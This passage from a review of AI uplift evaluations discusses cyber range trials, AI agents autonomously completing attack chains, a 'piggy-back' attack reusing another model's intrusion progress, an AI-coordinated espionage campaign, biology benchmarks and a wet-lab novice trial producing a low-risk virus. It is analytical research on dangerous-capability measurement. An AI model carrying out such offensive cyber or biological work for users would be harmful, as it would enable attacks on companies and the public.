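A hacking competition produced the opposite pattern. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't, and found large productivity gains for experienced teams but weaker results for less skilled ones. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. They also used agents instead of chatbots, and beginners may find agents harder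 to supervise.

The speed figures cover only participants who finished, so they may understate how much time AI saved. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish who would otherwise have failed, those people probably took longer than the rest.

The trial tested the models with their safeguards on. Half of the people with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The results are relevant to what the public could do with these models in late 2025, but someone using a model without safeguards might have done better.

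### Where novices stopped

AI helped novices most with the first questions in the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than improving their performance at every stage. A security expert listing the steps of an attack would have little reason to include getting started or not giving up, but these may determine whether a novice reaches the later steps.

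It is hard to tell from such a trial whether AI also helped with the later questions. In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices in each arm, 40 of those without AI answer the first question, and 32 of those 40 (80%) answer the second. With AI, 60 answer the first question, but the additional 20 are weaker and only 8 of them answer the second, so 40 of the 60 (67%) succeed. AI would appear to have made people worse at the second question, even though it had no effect on their ability to answer it and more people did so. Starting some participants at the second question would avoid this problem, but the trial would then no longer measure how much AI helps them reach it.

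Almost nobody finished the harder chains, so their completion rates can't show which part stopped people. To find that out, an evaluator would need to know how many people reached each question and how many of them answered it, which RAND's summary doesn't report.

RAND recommends concentrating measurement on bottlenecks where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. If only 10% of novices get past a step, raising that to 20% doubles the number who continue, whereas raising another step from 80% to 90% adds only an eighth. An uplift trial can find a step that stops most novices if the tasks include it and enough people reach it. Google DeepMind looked for something slightly different when it asked experts which phases cost the most.

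*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) observes that uplift results depend on the participants, the time allowed and the tasks. Eight hours is a short time to learn to attack a network, and a motivated criminal could spend months on it.

### The same challenges with an agent

For the RAND paper *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model run commands on a computer. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their instructions and intervened only to get around processes that had stopped responding.

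The novices and AI agents attempted the same challenges, so their results can be compared directly. The comparison can only be coarse, though, because RAND's summaries don't give the agents' results for individual steps or the number of attempts.

| Challenge | People using 2025 chatbots | Claude Code in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest attack chain | AI raised completion by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants | Completed in under an hour |
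| Harder attack chains | Almost nobody finished | Completed in under an hour each |

Within months of the trial, AI could handle harder chains that an evaluator would have listed as out of reach based on the trial's results. But the second study both used newer models and let them act on their own. RAND did not test the 2025 models as agents on these challenges or give the 2026 agents to novices, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

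Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* tested three models as agents on ten challenges based on real vulnerabilities. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also in RAND's trial. The agents were generally very good at directed tasks, but less effective and more expensive when they had less direction. Some of the difficulty RAND's participants had may therefore have come from working through a chatbot, where a person has to decide what to ask, carry out the advice and report what happened. This inference is tentative because the two studies used different challenges.

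Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but the second study included no novices. A researcher who avoids technical language still knows that the challenge has a solution, and can spot a stalled process or a false report of success more easily than a beginner.

A reported crime gives the conclusion some support. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes an inexperienced attacker who breached 14 companies by leaving most of the work to agents, though he made serious mistakes in his own work. One successful attacker doesn't show how often beginners succeed, because failed attempts are rarely reported.

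### Who organises the attack

The trial provides little evidence of how an agent would organise an attack on its own. The participants decided what to ask the chatbot and what to do with its answers, and the questions in each chain divided the work for them. An agent might avoid any mistakes they made in choosing what to ask, but it might also fail at something they handled without help, such as noticing that a program had frozen. RAND's second study shows that agents could complete the chains, but its summary doesn't describe how they did it.

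Organisation can matter more than the number of techniques an attacker knows. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a cyber espionage campaign it had disrupted, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as medium-risk actors. They differed from those actors in using an AI agent to coordinate the attack. Anthropic points out that MITRE ATT&CK doesn't yet cover this kind of autonomous coordination, so an evaluator who built a test from that catalogue could include every technique in the campaign and still omit the coordination that made it dangerous.

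Unlike RAND's trial, a later experiment, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared unaided people, people aided by AI and an AI agent on the same simulated network. The researchers recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in the network, and the researchers also ran the same AI setup once without a person.

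| | Average findings | Average score | Reached the internal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 5.6 | 26.75 | 3 of 20 |
| People with AI | 15.3 | 65.95 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 22 | 76 | No |

The agent scored higher than the average aided person but never got beyond the outward-facing part of the network. A total score alone would not have shown this. The agent had only one run, which is weak evidence that it couldn't get further. An agent as likely to succeed as the aided people would still fail a single run 35% of the time. The model was also different from those in RAND's studies, and the participants weren't novices.

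Yu and colleagues also recorded what people contributed. All 20 aided participants began by handing the whole task to the agent, but they intervened 1,131 times in total. In nearly half of these interventions, participants told the agent what to do next, and the largest share, 31%, came while they were trying to extend an attack after gaining access. An evaluator can use this record to see where people were still directing the work, but it doesn't prove that the agent needed their help each time, since 55% of the instructions about what to do next left it on the path it was already following.

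The three groups also found different things. The researchers catalogued 128 distinct findings, of which 58 came from aided but not unaided people and 16 from unaided but not aided people. People made 120 of the findings in total, so the agent alone must have made the other 8. Some of these may be minor. Still, a list compiled from any one group's work would have missed some of what the others found.

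### Building on another agent's progress

During the second RAND study, one AI model used progress that another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues call this a "piggy-back" attack. They warn that if an organisation only partly repairs a system after a break-in, an agent might exploit what remains in less time and at lower cost than benchmarks suggest. Investigators would also find it harder to work out who did what.

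Most decompositions assume a single attacker who starts with an untouched system. If an earlier intruder has already completed the first six of ten steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 66% chance of finishing instead of 35%, with the same skill. A list of ten required steps would still count those six as work for the agent.

Interviews could easily miss this possibility. The critical decision method asks experts about incidents in which they made the decisions themselves, so their accounts will tend to describe their own work from start to finish. Irregular's attack trees could represent it more easily, because they record the preconditions for each step, which either the agent or a previous intruder could have met.

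The same behaviour is a problem when the evaluator wants to measure what one model can do alone. Resetting the system before every run prevents one model from getting credit for another's work, but removes a condition that an attacker might find in a real network. In its summary, RAND doesn't say which model benefited, how much it saved, or whether that run counts towards the reported times and costs. RAND observed this only once, which is enough to show that reuse can happen but not how often agents would look for a chance to do it.

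### The case for active defenders

The challenges in RAND's second study do little to distinguish between strong models, since both Claude models solved them cheaply. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests of passive, vulnerable systems are approaching saturation, and that evaluations should include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They expected the same of AISI's ranges, and the Zero Energy results in December support that forecast.

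Sperisen and colleagues also argue that AI may be making defenders more capable, which a test of attack alone can't measure. If attackers and defenders both improve, an agent's growing success against an unchanging target will overstate the growth in real risk. The size of that error depends on how many defenders adopt the new tools, and RAND's concern about unpatched systems is a reason to expect many won't.

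A defender can make retries less useful. If an agent must complete ten steps, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt and one retry per step, it finishes 90% of the time. If each failure has a 50% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, it finishes 57% of the time. If every failure alerts someone, it finishes 35% of the time, the same as with no retries. A defender might also notice a successful step, which would reduce the agent's chances further.

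Experts can't fully specify such a test in advance, because the attacker's best next step depends on what the defender has just done. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that these evaluations are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent that fails against one company's security team might still succeed against a weaker one. AI agents could also act as the defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a competition in which agents attack and defend at the same time and have to keep their own services running. Using agents as defenders avoids hiring a security team for every run, but a change in the attacker's score could then come from a change in either model.

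## Laboratory expertise and the tests written from it

A cyberattack can take place entirely in software, but most biology experiments need someone to handle samples. An evaluator may therefore want to learn from laboratory experts both how they plan an experiment and how they get it to work. Interviews and think-aloud studies have captured the planning fairly well.

### How experts design an unfamiliar experiment

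Evaluators who can't question people with experience of a harmful activity have to rely on experts in neighbouring fields. *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993) examines how such experts approach a problem within their profession but outside their speciality. *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990) gives a detailed account of what appears to be the same experiment.

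Nineteen people thought aloud while designing a study for the manufacturer of Coca-Cola, which wanted to know exactly what people taste when they drink it. The "domain experts" had at least ten years' experience with experiments on the senses, and the "design experts" had as much experience with other kinds of experiments. The rest were graduate students, called intermediates, and undergraduates.

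| Group | People | Average minutes | Average designs proposed | Statements about design principles | Average uses of mental simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 20% | 0.5 |
| Intermediates | 3 | 9 | 2.0 | 20% | 3.0 |
| Design experts | 3 | 13 | 3.0 | 22% | 3.3 |
| Domain experts | 4 | 14 | 4.2 | 7% | 0.5 |

Schraagen expected experts to work through four goals: understand the problem, choose a general type of study, fill in its details, and control anything that might distort the results, such as the order in which people taste the drinks. Both groups of experts moved between these goals roughly as expected, while the beginners' moves were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

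The evidence for a shared order is limited. On the statistical test, a score above about 11.1 meant that a group departed significantly from the expected order. The design experts scored 9.3 and the intermediates 11.7, but each group had only three people. One person coded all the statements, with no check on whether another coder would have agreed.

In *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*, Schunn and Anderson report that the design experts reasoned in much the same order as the domain experts but produced considerably worse plans. Other domain experts rated the plans, and those of the design experts seemed perfectly logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. An evaluator who consults a good scientist from a neighbouring field could get a task decomposition with the same fault. Its phases would be in a sensible order, but another outsider would find it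 hard to notice the missing practical knowledge.

In mental simulation, a person imagines running the experiment and stops when they notice a problem. One design expert pictured someone finishing the first drink and realised that its taste might affect the second. He thought of several remedies but couldn't choose between them because he didn't know the field. Domain experts and beginners seldom used mental simulation. Schraagen's explanation is that beginners knew too little to do it, while domain experts already had workable designs in memory.

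An evaluator who scored mental simulation as a required step would therefore give the best performers the same low mark as the worst. An AI model trained on much of a field's literature might also skip the step, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the omission whether it resembled the best performers or the worst. The counts in the 1990 report don't support Schunn and Anderson's statement that the two groups of experts shared this strategy.

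The domain experts also devoted a smaller share of their statements to design principles, though the difference was only marginally significant. Schraagen had predicted this because he expected them to build the controls into their designs without mentioning them. An analyst who relied on their statements could conclude that these controls mattered less to specialists than to outsiders.

Domain experts made an average of 10.5 statements about the problem before they started on a solution, compared with 5.7 for design experts and 2.2 for beginners. One asked whether the complaints were really about taste, and listed other possible causes, including changed ingredients, detergent left in the bottles and poor marketing. Another would have started by asking the company whether it meant what it had asked. Most AI tests supply a fixed question with a known answer, so they can't measure whether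 a model would notice that the question was wrong.

Some approaches depended on one person's experience. A design expert who had recently studied how people perceive highways used the same technique to compare soft drinks. A colleague also saw the similarity and said he would ask the expert how he had done it. Scientists ordinarily ask colleagues for help, but a test of a single agent leaves this out unless the designer provides someone to ask.

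Schunn and Anderson raise two objections to drawing general conclusions from this experiment. The cola problem was closer to engineering than to testing a theory, and the participants saw no results. They suggest that the design experts might have produced much better experiments with even a little feedback. In their own study, 4 memory researchers, 6 psychologists from other areas and 30 undergraduates designed experiments on a computer that showed them simulated results. The psychologists shared many general skills that the undergraduates lacked.

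Those skills may not extend far beyond a profession. Schunn and Anderson describe an earlier study in which political scientists, chemists and students proposed ways to improve Soviet agriculture. The chemists did no better than the students, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to apply whatever general skills they had. Brown and colleagues similarly caution that what CTA reveals about an expert's thinking is tied to the expert's field.

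### Teaching biology students from expert interviews

Schraagen noted that courses on experimental design didn't explicitly teach the order in which experts pursue their goals, and suggested teaching it. David Feldon and colleagues tried something similar with biology students. *Translating Expertise Into Effective Instruction* (Feldon, Timmerman and colleagues, 2010) examined whether teaching based on cognitive task analysis affected the quality of students' laboratory reports and whether they stayed on the course. *Self-Efficacy Change Associated with a Cognitive Load-Based Intervention* (Feldon, Franco and colleagues, 2018) analysed a larger group of 2,078 students from five consecutive terms of an introductory course.

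Feldon interviewed three experts in biological research to prepare the teaching materials. The comparison was unusually careful because the same professor, a winner of several teaching awards, presented both versions of the lectures in the same setting. He first recorded eight short lectures in his own words, on topics such as forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment and drawing conclusions from data. He then saw the scripts based on the interviews for the first time and used them to record a second set on the same topics. In the larger study, 1,052 students watched the scripted lectures and 1,026 watched the originals. Neither the students nor their laboratory teaching assistants knew about the study.

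The professor's own lectures stated principles and illustrated them with examples, but lacked the detailed sequence of actions and decisions that the scripted versions provided. He had covered the right topics, so a checklist of topics would not have revealed the gap. An evaluator who checks only whether a decomposition mentions "design the experiment" could miss the same kind of omission.

Students who watched the scripted lectures wrote significantly better laboratory reports at the end of term, but the improvement may have been small. With more than a thousand students in each group, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation could be statistically significant, before adjusting for the grouping of students into classes. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

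In *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, Feldon and Stowe used an experiment of this kind, which was still under way, to look for the source of the advantage. CTA usually changes both a lesson's content and its presentation, so their effects are hard to separate. They found that the more specific content explained significantly more of the advantage than the choice between a procedural and a conceptual format. For an evaluator, this suggests that the detail an interview produces is more valuable than the sequence of steps an analyst arranges it into.

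The reason the detail helped is less certain. Feldon and colleagues argued that ordinary lectures force students to work out missing steps, which burdens their working memory. But when 42 other students rated on a nine-point scale how much mental effort the videos required, the averages were almost the same, at 5.35 for the scripted version and 5.56 for the ordinary one.

The students in the larger study also became more confident with the scripted lectures, but their confidence afterwards did not significantly predict the quality of their reports once the researchers controlled for earlier confidence, gender and reasoning ability. Evaluators running uplift trials should therefore be wary of participants' own estimates of how much an AI model helped them.

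All of this teaching concerned planning and interpretation, and the outcome measured was a written report, so the trials don't show whether CTA would have made anyone better at carrying out the experiments.

### Knowledge that is missing from the instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins studied that problem in physics. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed scientists in British laboratories who were trying to build a new type of gas laser. Published articles described the design, but Collins found no one who had built a working laser from them alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in contact with someone from a laboratory that already had one, though some who had such contact still failed.

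The length of certain electrical leads was one of the things that mattered. A scientist who copied a working laser closely might keep the leads short without knowing why, while another who moved a component to a more convenient place would get a laser that didn't work. At first, even people with working lasers didn't realise the length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins distinguished five reasons why such knowledge fails to pass from one laboratory to another. They help to show what an interviewer can hope to learn:

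| Why it isn't passed on | What an interviewer could do |
|---|---|
| The scientist keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | Ask, if the scientist is willing to answer |
| The scientist doesn't realise that the other person needs to be told | Ask about novices' mistakes and failed attempts |
| Words are inadequate, but someone can point to it or show it | Watch the work, or use pictures |
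| Nobody has recognised that it matters | Compare laboratories where the method works with ones where it fails |
| People do it without being able to say how | Very little; a learner needs practice alongside someone skilled |

CTA is designed mainly to elicit the second kind, and its questions about cues and common errors should do that well. The fourth kind can be written down once someone discovers it. For example, once scientists knew that the length of the leads mattered, they could write "keep them short" as an ordinary instruction.

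Describing a bodily skill doesn't transfer it. An expert can explain that a screw should be tight but not too tight, and a CTA interviewer might learn what the expert feels for and what goes wrong, but anyone who hears this still has to develop the feel by tightening screws. An AI model could give excellent advice, covering everything the expert can put into words, to a person who doesn't yet have the manual skill to follow it.

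Tacit knowledge can stop being a barrier. A machine may hold a sample steady without anyone having to describe how a person does it, and a purchased component can replace one that took years of practice to make. An evaluator therefore has to separate the task's constraints from people's habits, as cognitive work analysis does.

### Turning laboratory knowledge into questions

*Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) attempts to test AI models on practical knowledge of this sort. Virologists wrote questions about problems that arise in laboratory work, including some that are hard to answer by searching the internet, and other virologists reviewed the questions. The final 322 combine text and images, and cover basic, tacit and visual knowledge.

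This was expert elicitation but not CTA, since the virologists wrote the items themselves. Asking them for problems that trip people up probably produced some of the material that a CTA interview would have. But the test couldn't cover knowledge the virologists didn't realize they had, or skills that a written answer can't demonstrate.

Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access and questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions those experts had answered.

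Both scores look low because one wrong judgement makes the whole answer count as wrong. If every question had five statements and each judgement were independent, the people's score of 22.1% would correspond to about 74% accuracy on single statements, and the model's 43.8% to about 85%. The model's lead is still substantial, but scoring about twice as high doesn't mean that it knew twice as much.

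Specialists may average a low score because the questions are difficult, or because the questions depend on experience that one laboratory has and another equally good one lacks. Review by other virologists makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The surgeons' lists of steps had the same problem.

LAB-Bench covers more of a biologist's desk work. Laurent, Janizek and colleagues (2024) at FutureHouse, a research non-profit, wrote more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about tasks such as reading scientific literature, interpreting figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. People with biology training wrote some of the questions, and software generated others from templates or databases. For questions about laboratory procedures, the writers introduced an error into a published procedure and asked which change would correct the result. The hardest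 group of questions involves multi-step planning problems in cloning, a routine way of copying a piece of DNA inside bacteria.

Every question includes an option to answer that there isn't enough information, so the researchers could report how often a model was right when it chose to answer, as well as how often it was right overall. A model that guesses when unsure and one that declines to answer can get the same overall score, but a novice following the one that guesses would waste more materials.

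Expert biologists outperformed 2024 models in most categories. That advantage has since shrunk, and in developers' own tests in 2025, newer models scored close to or above the experts on some parts. The o3 result is also from early 2025, several model generations ago, so neither benchmark's original results are a reliable guide to current systems.

Even a perfect score on written troubleshooting questions would not show that an AI model can identify a problem in the laboratory, because the person who writes each question decides which facts are relevant and states them clearly. In a laboratory, someone first has to notice that something has gone wrong, and then decide which of many small irregularities to report. The domain experts in Schraagen's experiment did some of this when they questioned the manufacturer's account of the complaints. A model that answers the written questions well may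 still depend on a person who can recognize the problem and describe it.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested that dependence directly. Participants without specialist training attempted eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some with access to AI models and others with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, so lack of time is less likely to explain failure than in RAND's eight-hour cyber trial.

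Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The absolute gain depends on the starting accuracy. If people without AI answered 5% of the questions correctly, for example, people with AI would answer about 21% correctly. The effect is still much clearer than in the cyber trial, where the results were compatible with no benefit.

Four of the eight sets had expert scores. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of those four, but the experts had only the internet. The comparison therefore shows that AI can make up for missing training on these problems, but not how far ahead an expert with AI would be.

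The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did. Some participants presumably asked poor questions, ignored good answers or trusted bad ones. An evaluator would therefore underestimate what the model could do by testing only assisted novices, and overestimate what a novice could get from it by testing only the model. In the cyber range experiment by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, people often got further into the network than the agent did alone.

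Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. They may not have known what a complete answer would contain, but their reports suggest that something other than refusals held their scores down.

Every task in the eight sets ends with an answer on a screen. The sets cover some of the planning that Schraagen and Feldon studied, but none of the physical handling that made the laser hard to build.

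### An AI model that proposes and people who carry out

In *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research* (2025), OpenAI moved from questions to physical experiments. It worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, to test whether GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning method. The organisms and materials were harmless, and success was easy to measure by counting the correct copies obtained from a fixed amount of DNA.

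In each round, GPT-5 proposed a set of changes to the method, scientists carried them out, and the model used the results to make its next proposals. The scientists did not steer the model towards particular ideas, so that OpenAI could attribute the ideas to the model. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original method. It combined improvements to two different stages, and the effects of these improvements multiplied.

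Cloning often yields more copies than a scientist needs, so a 79-fold gain in efficiency does not mean a 79-fold gain in speed. A scientist who needs one copy and already has a hundred gains nothing from having 7,900. The improvement matters most when the ordinary method barely works or a project needs many different copies. An evaluator would have to know whether cloning was a bottleneck in the activity of concern before treating the result as evidence of greater risk.

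OpenAI also had a laboratory robot carry out some of the work. The robot produced fewer copies than people did, although the improved method still beat the original. The same written instructions therefore gave different results when a robot followed them instead of a person. If such a trial fails, the evaluator can't tell from the final count whether the model's idea was bad or a good idea was carried out badly. Repeating a known method alongside each new proposal helps the evaluator tell which happened.

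In a later project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system ran more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40%. People still had to prepare and maintain the equipment, but scientists no longer had to perform each reaction by hand.

A bench scientist usually designs an experiment, carries it out and notices things that were not part of the plan. In OpenAI's arrangement, the model received only what people or instruments recorded, so an odd colour or an unexpected delay would reach it only if someone thought to report it. The model's advantage was that it could suggest many variations at once without doing the tedious work of testing them.

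How quickly an agent can get experimental results affects which of an expert's habits a test should require. The design experts in Schraagen's study imagined each experiment in advance partly because they had no results to learn from, and Schunn and Anderson thought feedback might have corrected their impractical plans. An agent with a fast laboratory can try a doubtful idea and see what happens, but foresight matters as much for an agent as for a person when the user has enough material for only one attempt.

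## A trial of AI-assisted novices in a biology laboratory

Trained scientists carried out GPT-5's cloning proposals. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American research non-profit, tested whether AI could help people with little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the eight-week randomised trial of 153 participants. The participants did all the physical work, so the trial measures uplift for people, not the abilities of an autonomous agent.

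### Goals without protocols

Participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could search the web and watch videos, but only the AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so refusals should have been less of an obstacle than in RAND's cyber trial.

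The trial had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which models the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and the virus can't reproduce by itself.

For each task, participants received a goal but no protocol. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, and 39 four-hour sessions. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

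The tasks in the core sequence depended on each other less than they would in a real project. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but the researchers supplied the DNA they needed for it. Participants who failed at cloning could therefore still attempt virus production, and mistakes in cloning could not affect the later work.

### More progress but no more completions

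Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group's completion rate for the core sequence was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval for this risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. With two more finishers, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

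The AI group came closest to a clear benefit in cell culture. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant among all participants, but it was among those who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%). The researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier.

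Hong and colleagues then divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group did better at every step except completing the cloning task.

When so few people finish, a group can lead at nearly every step and still have fewer finishers by chance. If AI made completion 1.4 times as likely, raising the rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, the AI group would have about seven finishers on average, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group would still have fewer finishers in more than one in five such trials.

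The researchers had planned for a much larger effect. At the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A benefit of that size would matter to an evaluator.

Early gains can also disappear before the end of a task. In the cloning task, the AI group led at the first six steps but fell behind at the seventh. As in RAND's trial, people who needed AI to get past the early steps may be less able to finish than people who didn't.

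Active Site describes the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances for its three tasks. Multiplying the separate success rates gives the right answer only if the tasks are independent, and they weren't. Everyone who produced the virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so the calculation needs only the rates for cloning and virus production. Multiplying those two rates from the table gives 2.8% for the AI group and 2.2% for the internet group. The actual rate was about twice as high for the AI group and three times as high for the internet group, presumably because the same people tended to succeed at both tasks. Only nine people completed the sequence, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but an evaluator who multiplied the separate rates would have underestimated how many novices could complete all three tasks.

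After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

The observed ratio for the core sequence was 0.79, a deficit, but the model estimates 1.32, a gain. The estimate is higher because the model treats AI's effects on the different tasks as related, so the good result in cell culture raises the estimates for the others. This is reasonable if AI helps similarly across tasks, but the cloning results give reason to doubt that it does.

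The effect was probably smaller than the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based problems. The two studies' 95% intervals don't overlap, though the comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, while the laboratory trial measured completed tasks.

### What counted as a step

Ten of the 22 steps required little or no laboratory skill. In all four tasks, participants completed the first step by reporting that they had started. In three of the tasks, the second step was to request any materials and the third was to request the right ones. A lead for the AI group at these steps is evidence that AI helped people begin and plan, which could matter a great deal to a novice working alone, but it is weak evidence that AI made them better at handling samples.

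The AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps are not independent. Someone who completes a task counts at every step in it, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead through its later steps. The result is closer to four comparisons than to 22. Chance would almost never produce such a lead across 22 independent steps, but even if the four tasks were unrelated, it would put the AI group ahead in all of them one time in 16.

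The number of steps depends on how the researchers divided the work. Active Site's summary lists 17 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 16 of them. The researchers had also registered a milestone for each task in advance. Ten people in each group reached the milestone for virus production, so the success rate was very slightly lower in the AI group. The list of 22 steps used an easier intermediate standard for that task, which put the AI group ahead.

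The same milestone was not a necessary step. Fourteen people in the AI group met the final standard for virus production but only ten met the milestone, so at least four met the standard without first meeting the milestone. The researchers had lowered the final standard after the trial, before they knew who was in which group, which probably explains why more people met it than met the milestone. An evaluator who treated the milestone as a requirement would have counted these four people as unable to produce the virus.

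### Where the AI models went wrong

Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. Cloning was harder because it required analysing DNA sequences and choosing the right pieces and materials. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones at a similar rate.

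A later analysis found that the trial's step count had hidden many of these errors. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a review of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. The trial had recorded 56 people in this group as requesting the correct materials for cloning, but many of them had also requested incorrect ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people's last attempts used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.

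This changes which step seems to have been the main obstacle. Twelve people in the AI group completed the cloning task. If 56 had a workable plan, 21% of them succeeded at the hands-on work, which suggests that a lack of manual skill stopped most people. If only 29 had a workable plan, 41% of them succeeded, and about half of those who requested materials failed at a choice they could have made correctly on a computer.

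Rodriguez, Mak and Admans say 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. The recount covers only the AI group, so it can't explain why the internet group did about as well without the models' advice.

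An evaluator could ask an AI agent to make this choice directly, since it involves no physical work. A correct answer would show that the agent could remove one obstacle for a novice.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's votes may have been split between several models, so video was not necessarily more helpful than AI as a whole. Video would be useful to a beginner because it can show what careful handling or healthy cells look like, and Collins had found that scientists could not always put such things into words.

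The models could also analyse photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### What the experts expected

The trial's designers used pilot work to estimate how many people would succeed, so their planning figures can be compared with the results:

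| Task | Success expected without AI | Actual success without AI | Gain expected from AI | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 5 points | 14 points |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 27 points | −3 points |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 21 points | 6 points |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 21.6 points | −1.4 points |

The designers expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the opposite happened. They also expected cloning to be the easiest of the three tasks for people without AI, but most of them failed. So few people had met the standard for moving on from micropipetting, the warm-up task, that the researchers relaxed it on the second day.

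Hong and colleagues say that cell culture proved much easier than anticipated, given that it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor. The figure they used for planning was almost exactly right, so their surprise must have come from a more general belief about tacit knowledge.

Forecasters outside the project were also too optimistic about the novices. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the completion rates for the core sequence (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

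| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median of virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest from the result, even though they knew the work best. People who do cloning routinely may underestimate how many ways a beginner can go wrong, just as the surgeons left out steps they no longer thought about. But with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

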